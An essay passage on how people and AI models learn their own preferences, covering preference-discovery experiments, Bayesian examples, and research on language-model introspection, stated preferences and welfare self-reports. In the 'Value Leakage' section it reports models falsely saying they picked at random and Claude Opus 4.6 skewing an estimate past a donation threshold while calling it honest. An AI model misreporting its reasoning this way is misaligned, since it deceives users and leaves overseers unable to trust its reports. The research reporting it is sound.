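Shoppers may behave a little like this. Houlding describes a study in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model of shoppers who tried brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than a model of shoppers who always bought the brand they expected to like best. The small difference suggests either that people don't explore much or that the two kinds of shopper are hard to tell apart from their purchases.

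Averaging over possible tastes also raises a problem that Cyert and DeGroot did not address. Suppose a woman thinks two sets of tastes are equally likely to be hers. Under the first, a concert is worth 2 and a football match 4. Under the second, the concert is worth 1 and the match 0. The match has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so 3 and 0 would represent the second set of tastes just as well, and then the concert would have the higher average, 2.5 against 2. She can't choose until she decides how to compare one possible set of tastes with another. Craig Boutilier solved this by assuming that the same outcomes are best and worst whatever her tastes are. Houlding points out that this rules out someone who doesn't know whether she prefers apples or bananas, if those are her only options. He develops a method of scaling that doesn't need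 the assumption.

### Tastes that people never discover

Cyert and DeGroot thought that consumers would usually come to know their own utility functions very precisely. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) suspected that people would often stop exploring too early, because trying something new means giving up something they already know they like. The researchers gave people artificial tastes in order to know what there was to discover.

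Researchers paid 646 people online to shop for ten imaginary fruits. For each participant, they gave every fruit a fixed value, drawn at random between 50 and 80 points, and kept it hidden. Participants saw only a starting guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Bread was always available and worth a known 65 points. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, participants had three or six units of money to spend on bread and whichever fruits the shop had in stock.

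Only 15.9% of the people with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50.2% of those with 20. Missing a fruit that was worse than bread did not hurt them, but even after 20 rounds, 42% had missed at least one fruit that was better than bread.

Their choices had largely settled by then. Among people with 20 rounds, 86% tried nothing new in the last three. This was partly sensible, since they had little time left to use what they learned. But an observer who saw them buying the same few things might have concluded that they knew their tastes, even though people who never try the alternatives also look consistent.

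People's remaining mistakes were mostly pessimistic. Suppose two fruits are both worth 70, but a participant's starting guesses are 90 and 50. She will buy the first fruit and learn that she was too optimistic. She may never buy the second and learn that she was too pessimistic. On average, participants' beliefs started out about right and ended 2.0 points too low after 20 rounds, or 2.9 after 10. If a low mood made someone give up walking, the same process could keep her from trying it again for years.

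The experiment can't show that people have to discover their real tastes, because the researchers built that need into the task. The task also made learning easier than usual, since one purchase revealed an item's exact value and the screen displayed it from then on. Even so, in 21% of choices participants bought an item they had tried when one they knew to be better was available, though usually not much better. In other ways the task was harder than real life, where people can smell a fruit or ask a friend about it.

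Participants still earned 85% of the maximum possible over 10 rounds and 90% over 20, so their ignorance didn't reduce their earnings much. That may be because the fruits differed so little. A person's possible careers probably differ by more, and each takes much longer to try.

### Learning from one's past choices

People can also learn about themselves from their past actions. Daryl Bem theorized that they do, and *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives a mathematical model of why they would need to. In the model, people remember their actions better than their motives. A woman may remember that she skipped the gym on Tuesday but forget how tired she was. If she remembered exactly why she skipped it, she would learn nothing more from the fact that she did.

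The agent in this model is unsure how strong her willpower is. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is strong. If it is, she gives in to temptation 10% of the time, and if it is weak, 60% of the time. After one lapse, the probability that her willpower is strong falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

If she remembers that the lapse happened at a wedding, where even strong-willed people give in 50% of the time and weak-willed people 70%, the probability that she is strong-willed falls only to 0.42. Her conclusion depends heavily on whether she remembers the excuse and whether the excuse is true. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect people to control themselves better if they keep records of what they do.

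An agent who knows that she will later judge herself by her actions has a reason to act well now, because a lapse would make her lose faith in herself. This self-signalling can help her keep to a diet, but it can also make her too strict. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who have little confidence in their willpower, and can't easily verify their excuses later, may treat every small decision as a test and become workaholics or misers. Some people seem to know that they are too strict. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, about a quarter of participants preferred a luxury such as a massage to cash of equal or greater value, and explained that they would have spent the cash on things like rent.

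Self-signalling makes a person's actions a less reliable guide to what she is like. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a heart problem took it out sooner, although how long they held it there couldn't change the condition of their heart. A woman who works late partly to prove to herself that she loves her job shouldn't later count the late nights as full evidence that she does, but she probably will if she has forgotten why she stayed.

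Actions are also weak evidence of what someone wants if she had no choice. The cellist can learn a lot from her attendance at rehearsals if she could have left at any time, and much less if her parents made her go. Bénabou and Tirole similarly argue that children whose parents control them closely get little chance to find out how much self-control they have. Their theory brings together many findings, but they acknowledge that nobody had directly tested whether people keep their own rules for the reason they propose.

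### Feelings as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that people learn what they value from reward, the brain's signal that something is good or bad. People feel this signal as pleasure, disgust and so on. On this view, reward is evidence about a person's values, and like other evidence it can mislead.

Their example is a man eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys the taste and concludes that he values escamoles. When someone tells him that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy, and he raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. He then reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth, whatever his values were. This automatic aversion explains away much of the disgust, just as the soundproof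 room explained away the students' low mood. He therefore undoes part of the earlier reduction, even if he still feels a little sick.

A person can learn about her values only if her beliefs about them refer to something. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up essay, compares values to an object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there in the next scene. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that assuming a consistent set of them gives a shorter description of her rewards. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people's rewards might not fit any such description, in which case there would be no values to learn.

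Some critics objected that values often change. Someone who says "I used to care deeply about football" isn't admitting she was wrong about herself. The essay replies that an observer could tell a change in values from a corrected belief by looking back. If a woman's rewards fit one set of values before she had children and another set afterwards, her values changed. If a man who thought he wanted power finds that he hates stepping on other people to get it, and he would have hated it at any earlier time too, only his belief has changed.

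This definition of the difference is reasonable but hard to apply. People can't replay what they felt five years ago the way a viewer can replay a video, and their memories may be wrong. The students who changed their minds about busing thought they had always held their new view. A person who wants to know whether her values have changed needs a record of them from the earlier time.

The other main objection is that an agent can't tell errors from values by looking at the rewards alone. When a drug feels wonderful, one person says it is interfering with his brain and another says he has found something he loves, and both descriptions fit everything they have felt. A commenter on the essay describes someone who takes an allergy pill that makes her sleepy. At first she regards the tiredness as an unwanted side effect. As it gets stronger, she stops caring about her work and just wants to go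 to bed, having at some point begun to treat the pill's effect as her own wish.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that people know something about how rewards go wrong. If half a television screen turns blue, a viewer assumes the television is faulty, because televisions often fail that way and objects rarely turn into blue rectangles. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that some uncertainty may remain however much evidence a person has. In a standard statistical model of a gas, even someone who knew the speed of every particle could not calculate the temperature with complete certainty. Two people with the same rewards but different starting assumptions may therefore reach different conclusions about their values.

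The reply works best when there is separate evidence about the cause of a feeling. Experimenters can show what a drug or a sleepless night does to people in general, and a person can use that to interpret her own case. But she can learn only that the pill made her want to go to bed from this evidence, and she still has to decide whether a wish with that cause counts as hers.

### Whether a woman dislikes her job

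A simple example shows how someone could explain away a feeling in practice. A woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she dislikes her job. Each evening she writes down whether the day was good or bad. These invented probabilities describe how often she would report a bad day:

| | If she dislikes the job | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After a sleepless night | 0.9 | 0.7 |

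If she is rested and reports a bad day, the probability that she dislikes the job becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

If she hasn't slept, the same report raises it only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

After a sleepless night, a bad report is weaker evidence that she dislikes the job, because she would probably have had a bad day anyway. When she is rested, a bad report is four times as likely if she dislikes the job as if she doesn't (0.8 / 0.2), but when she is sleepless it is only about 1.3 times as likely (0.9 / 0.7).

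Mistakes about her state add up quickly. Suppose she makes three independent bad reports, all after sleepless nights, but interprets them as if she had been rested. To update on several reports, she can multiply the odds that she dislikes the job by the ratio for each one:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4^3 \approx 27.4$$

That is a probability of 0.96, so she will feel almost certain. With the correct ratio of 9/7, the odds are about 0.91 and the probability is 0.48. If she always writes after bad nights, more reports may only make her more confident.

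If she instead says after a sleepless night that the day was good, the probability that she dislikes the job falls from 0.30 to 0.13, almost as far as the 0.10 it would reach if she were rested. Sleep loss is another possible explanation for a bad day but not for a good one, so she should discount bad reports after a sleepless night much more than good ones.

### Recording, comparing and waiting

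She can make these corrections only if she knows what state she was in, so she should record it with each report. If she doesn't, and half her nights are sleepless, one bad report raises her estimate to 0.45, a compromise between the two cases. She should write down how many hours she slept instead of how impaired she feels, since people may not notice the effects of lost sleep. She could also record her mood and the time of day.

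She also needs reports made in different states. If she writes only on Sunday nights, she can't tell whether she dislikes her job or Sunday nights. Comparing rested and sleepless days at the same job would show how much sleep matters to her. She could also rate something she is confident she likes, such as seeing a close friend, on both kinds of day. If she usually enjoys it but rates it badly after sleepless nights, she has some evidence for a figure like the 0.7 in the table.

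Three bad reports that all come from one argument with her manager are not independent. If the second and third only repeat the first, her estimate should still be 0.36 after three reports made following sleepless nights.

Explaining away can also go wrong when the state is a consequence of the thing she is trying to learn about. Suppose she sleeps badly *because* she dreads going to work. If she would have a sleepless night 50% of the time if she disliked the job and 20% of the time if she didn't, the sleepless night is itself evidence. Together with the bad report, it gives odds of

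$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} \approx 1.4$$

and a probability of 0.58. Blaming her unhappiness on lack of sleep would then lead her to dismiss a symptom of the problem.

If she uses ratings from 0 to 10, she should first subtract any known effect of her state, then give more weight to the more precise ratings. When errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose σ is 1 when she is rested and 2 when she is tired, and tiredness also lowers her ratings by one point. If she rates the job 4 when rested and 2 when tired, she should correct the 2 to 3 and weight the two ratings 80% and 20%, which gives 3.8. Giving the tired rating less weight without correcting it would reduce the bias but not remove it.

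The example also shows when to put off a decision. Suppose quitting is worth 10 to her if she dislikes the job and −10 if she doesn't, and she can't get the job back. After one bad report when rested, quitting is worth about 2.6 on average (0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 10). If she waits for a second rested report and quits only if that is bad too, her average gain is about 4.3. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if she loses less than 1.7 by the delay. If the second report came after a sleepless night, her average gain would be only 3.1, so it is worth waiting longer for a rested one. If her only report was a bad one after a sleepless night, quitting would be worth −2.9, although it would seem to be worth 2.6 if she forgot about the lack of sleep.

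This is an argument for delaying choices that are hard to undo. Houlding similarly criticizes a theory in which people act as though their present preferences will last, because they may commit early to things that are hard to reverse. But Delaney and colleagues' results suggest not delaying choices that are easy to reverse. The woman would lose little by spending a week on another team, and it might correct a belief that she would otherwise never test.

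### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All these calculations depend on the four probabilities in the table, and the woman can't learn them just by observing what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out their objective and their mistakes at the same time.

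They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function *R* assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, including any mistakes. This behaviour is the agent's policy, π, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π, and many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same π. Suppose a man accepts overtime whenever his manager offers it. He may like overtime and choose what he likes, hate it and always choose what he hates, or not care either way and accept out of habit.

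The second explanation sounds absurd, but it fits everything he does. In general, define −*p* as a planner that treats every reward function as if it were the opposite one. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who pursues an objective sensibly therefore behaves the same as someone who pursues the opposite objective perversely. Watching the man in more situations won't help, because both explanations fit even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation. This ambiguity is much worse than the arbitrary scale of utilities, since doubling every utility leaves the ranking unchanged but reversing their signs reverses it.

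When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so an objective and its opposite are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does". Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation probably has to be longer because it must specify the person's mistakes in detail, such as how much an anchor affects what he would pay for wine and for chocolate. The result about opposite objectives doesn't depend on this claim.

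An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. If a man keeps missing trains, his friends conclude that he is disorganised, not that he wants to miss them.

People can draw on feelings and memories as well as their behaviour, but they still need assumptions to interpret them. Hardly anyone would question the woman's assumption that she would report more bad days if she disliked her job, but if she had swapped the 0.8 and the 0.2, the same bad report would have lowered her estimate from 0.30 to 0.10. It is less obvious that her rested reports are the ones to trust, since she might see her job most clearly when she is too tired to make excuses for it. An artificial agent, such as a language model, would need similar assumptions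 to interpret its own behaviour.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers people's preferences on the explicit assumption that they may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. It models temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. A doughnut one step away can then seem better than a healthier lunch further on, even to someone who preferred the lunch when she set out.

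In one test, Evans and his co-authors gave their program three trips by the same imaginary person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, the person took a long detour that avoided passing the doughnut shop. A program that ignored temptation would infer that the person preferred doughnuts and treat the detour as random. Their program could explain the detour as a way of avoiding temptation, and it estimated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

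The inference depends on which mistakes the program considers. In a related example, the same detour could mean that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. Observers can also mistake indecision for error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to an observer who assumes they always have a preference.

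Evans and colleagues compared their program's answer with human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the program's 0.59, but people who were guessing might have produced the same result. Even closer agreement would show only that the program's assumptions match most people's. The diner is imaginary, so she has no true preference beyond any the researchers might give her. A real diner could be asked, but her answer would be another report that someone has to interpret.

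## What AI systems report about their own preferences

Morris and his co-authors had to estimate people's true priorities from their choices. With a language model, researchers can know the right answer in advance, because they can draw a preference at random and train the model to choose by it before asking what it prefers. They can also ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't look back at its earlier answers. "Preference" here means only a ranking that appears in a model's choices or answers, so this method works whether or not a model wants anything in the way a person does.

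### Installing a preference and asking about it

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the task with homes and films for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights.

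The models learned to choose as intended. Weights estimated from their new choices correlated 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the researchers had drawn. In separate conversations, the models imagined making a character's choice and reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models used. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

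A correlation of 0.54 may reflect less detailed self-knowledge than it seems to. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported +50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one would reach about 0.87. If it got the sign right only about four times in five, it would still reach 0.54. So the correlation shows that the models' reports were partly accurate, but not that they captured how strong each preference was.

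The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not installed, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Accuracy on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because a model's general ideas about Jean Valjean could guide both the choices it makes as him and its report. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale.

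Plunkett and his co-authors built on a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to make risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the conversation hinted at their training. Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code, and those models could describe their code as insecure.

A model could give accurate reports like these without looking inward. People who take big gambles tend to describe themselves as bold, so training a model to gamble might also make it more likely to describe itself as bold. Plunkett and his co-authors accept that their fine-tuning could have taught the model accurate reports along with the preferences. The reports would still be useful, but we couldn't count on them to be accurate about preferences that came from somewhere else.

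### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

Researchers can also compare choosers with observers using AI models. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that others can't get from its behaviour, it should predict its own answers better than a second model that has studied them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pairs of models on examples of one model's behaviour. They then asked both to predict features of that model's answers to new questions, such as the answer's second letter or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option.

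| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More examples didn't close the gap. When the researchers trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, its predictions also matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although they had not retrained it to make predictions.

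Binder and his co-authors suggest that a model works out internally what it would answer and then reports the property it was asked about. This would give the model a real advantage over an observer in predicting its choices, but it would not tell the model why it makes them. It would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

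Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model could predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training had started. For pairs of sentences, they measured which one each model was more likely to produce:

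$$\Delta = \log P(\text{sentence 1}) - \log P(\text{sentence 2})$$

They also asked the models which sentence was better English. If model A can introspect, its answers should match its own Δ more closely than they match the Δ of a very similar model. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's Δ, but the researchers detected no further improvement when they compared a model's answers with its own Δ.

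The two results are compatible. Binder trained models to predict themselves and compared them with quite different models, while Song used models without this training and compared them with nearly identical ones. A nearly identical model might have predicted Binder's models as well as they predicted themselves, and training might have given Song's models an advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models predict themselves best because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information.

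More recent evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, do. But the other models came from different families, so similarity could again explain the advantage. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models had to report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the models seem to have given a plausible explanation that any outsider could have given.

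*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models could sometimes tell that researchers had altered their internal activity. The new study tested four other models and added cases where only the prompt's wording pushed the model toward a concept. The models often reported these as internal alterations too, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel think Plunkett's experiment ruled out guessing from the input, but that the models in it may have relied on stored knowledge about themselves, as people choosing homes may have done.

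*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the model to see whether the same computation produces both the decision and the report. If it does, the report is more likely to change when the decision does.

### How stable stated preferences are

Most of the AI preferences that worry safety researchers arose without anyone intending them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by having 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a random utility model like Thurstone's to the answers. More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about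 ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny valuing nationalities differently if asked directly.

Mazeika and his co-authors showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, a sensible precaution because some models favour whichever option comes first. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always did so, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. But combining the two orders can hide this bias, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent.

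Critics also object that Mazeika's models had to favor one option. According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a ranking of countries appears when researchers don't offer a neutral answer, and such results are largely a product of the method. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so on 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

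This is a good reason to doubt that the preferences are strong, but not that they exist. An indifferent model would choose at random when forced to pick, and a cautious answer of "depends" may come from training. But a model that only slightly favours one country and picks it every time will appear to have a strong preference.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task affected their preferences much more than rewording the question did. The models ranked broad categories of outcome in roughly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47.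 For example, a model that valued one life in one region as much as four in another might value it as much as about ten, or about 1.6, when writing something else.

The task also affected answers that don't concern values, such as which countries are more democratic or have higher life expectancy. These answers differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, against 40% for subjective questions such as which country has better "vibes". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced of the five models, had the highest number of significant differences, perhaps partly because small shifts are easier to detect when a model's answers are less random.

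Some of a model's inconsistency follows a pattern even when the wording and order are fixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single model can contain several rankings, much as Aronowitz's Masha plans lunch by rules she has rejected. Averaging the model's answers could then give a ranking that it never uses.

### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

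Mazeika and his co-authors found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. These answers are still stated preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted a ranking for each of seven models, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. The outcome ranked high for that model in one version and low in the other.

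Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6). The models could do better work, since their work after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So consequences can influence a model's work, but its finer rankings had little or no effect. Perhaps the models cared only slightly more about the higher-ranked outcomes, which would still be consistent with an orderly set of choices.

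*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers measured their preferences directly than when the models played strategic games. This gap looks like people's tendency to present themselves as more generous than they act.

Preferences can also influence answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then told them to pick randomly between two activities for an undecided user. In GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the picks tended to follow the stated preferences. In another test, the user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude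 Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just past the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. In a smaller, exploratory experiment, models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that Zhou and Ackerman's result may not hold for every task.

In the leisure test, the models' stated preferences were a reasonable guide to what they did, but their accounts of how they had chosen were often false. They mostly said they had picked at random, sometimes even when a summary of their reasoning showed them deliberately choosing the activity they preferred. A shopper who denies that an item's position influenced her is presumably sincere, but a model may be concealing something that appears in its own reasoning. Better self-knowledge alone wouldn't correct that kind of false report.

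Other cases show no sign of concealment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer always came first in the examples shown to models. The models then favoured the first answer on new questions too, and generally gave other reasons for their choice, much as shoppers praised the right-most stockings.

### Self-reports as evidence about welfare

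Some researchers hope to use an AI system's reported preferences to learn whether its life, if it has one, is going well. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences matched their behaviour. They asked Claude models what they would most like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. On average, Claude Opus 4 read 4.6 letters on its favourite topics and about two of each other kind. It still preferred its favourite topics when those letters cost ten times as much as criticism (6.0 letters against 4.0), but the preference nearly disappeared when reading criticism earned ten times the reward (3.6 against 3.3).

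Each condition had only ten runs, but the agreement is some evidence of a preference that isn't confined to one question. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because training could make a model both say that it likes discussing consciousness and choose letters about it, whether or not satisfying that preference benefits the model.

Answers about well-being were less stable. Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and the scores generally changed with irrelevant additions, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) finds that framing alone can shift models' self-reports, and therefore argues for scepticism when a company claims that its AI "reports being content".

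Training is a more serious confound, because it can make a report stable but uninformative. Tagliabue and Dung could not use most commercial models, since many refused to answer up to 80–100% of the time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from associating themselves with feelings. If developers train a model to say that it has no feelings, or that it is suffering, the model's saying so isn't evidence that it's true.

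Suppose a model is equally likely to be content or discontent, assuming it can be either. Its training makes it say that it is content 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. If it says that it is content, the probability that it is rises only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

If the model says that it is discontent, the probability that it is rises to 0.80. A report that goes against a model's training is therefore better evidence than one that follows it, unless something else explains the report, such as a user who has steered the conversation toward misery. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a developer can't find them by counting reports. The developer, like an observer who sees only behaviour, has to assume something about how reports and states are connected.

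Anthropic reports that the concern Claude Opus 5 expresses most often is the integrity of its self-reports. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model calls them unreliable 97% of the time. This agrees with much of the research, but it is also a self-report, and the model could have learned to say it in training. In an earlier post, *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thezvi warns that developers who rely on self-reports may improve the reports instead of the models' welfare.

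Plunkett's results suggest a partial remedy. Developers could train models to report accurately on things developers can check, and hope the accuracy carries over to things they can't. It did carry over from installed preferences to others, but only for choices between options with listed attributes. Binder's training in self-prediction brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Extending accuracy to reports of contentment would also be a bigger step, since a preference between cereals is much more like a preference between condos than either is like contentment.

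### The people who rate the answers

Developers shape what models say partly by training them to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The raters have the same difficulties with self-knowledge as everyone else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in an AI's responses with the responses they rated highly. Stated priorities and ratings were almost unrelated on average when the researchers measured the valued qualities using features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the responses.

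The raters may therefore have known their priorities better than the first comparison suggests. Someone who says she values clarity may reward responses that most people find clear, even if those responses lack the short sentences a researcher chose as a measure of clarity. Familiarity with language models had no detectable effect on the match, and question order had no clear effect on stated priorities.

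This kind of mismatch doesn't show how noisy the ratings are. Two raters with identical tastes can disagree often when the responses are almost equally good, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they value different things. Developers could learn more by having each rater judge some of the same pairs again on another day, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney patients. If raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other, noise is probably the main reason, though they may still share a bias, such as preferring an AI that sounds content.
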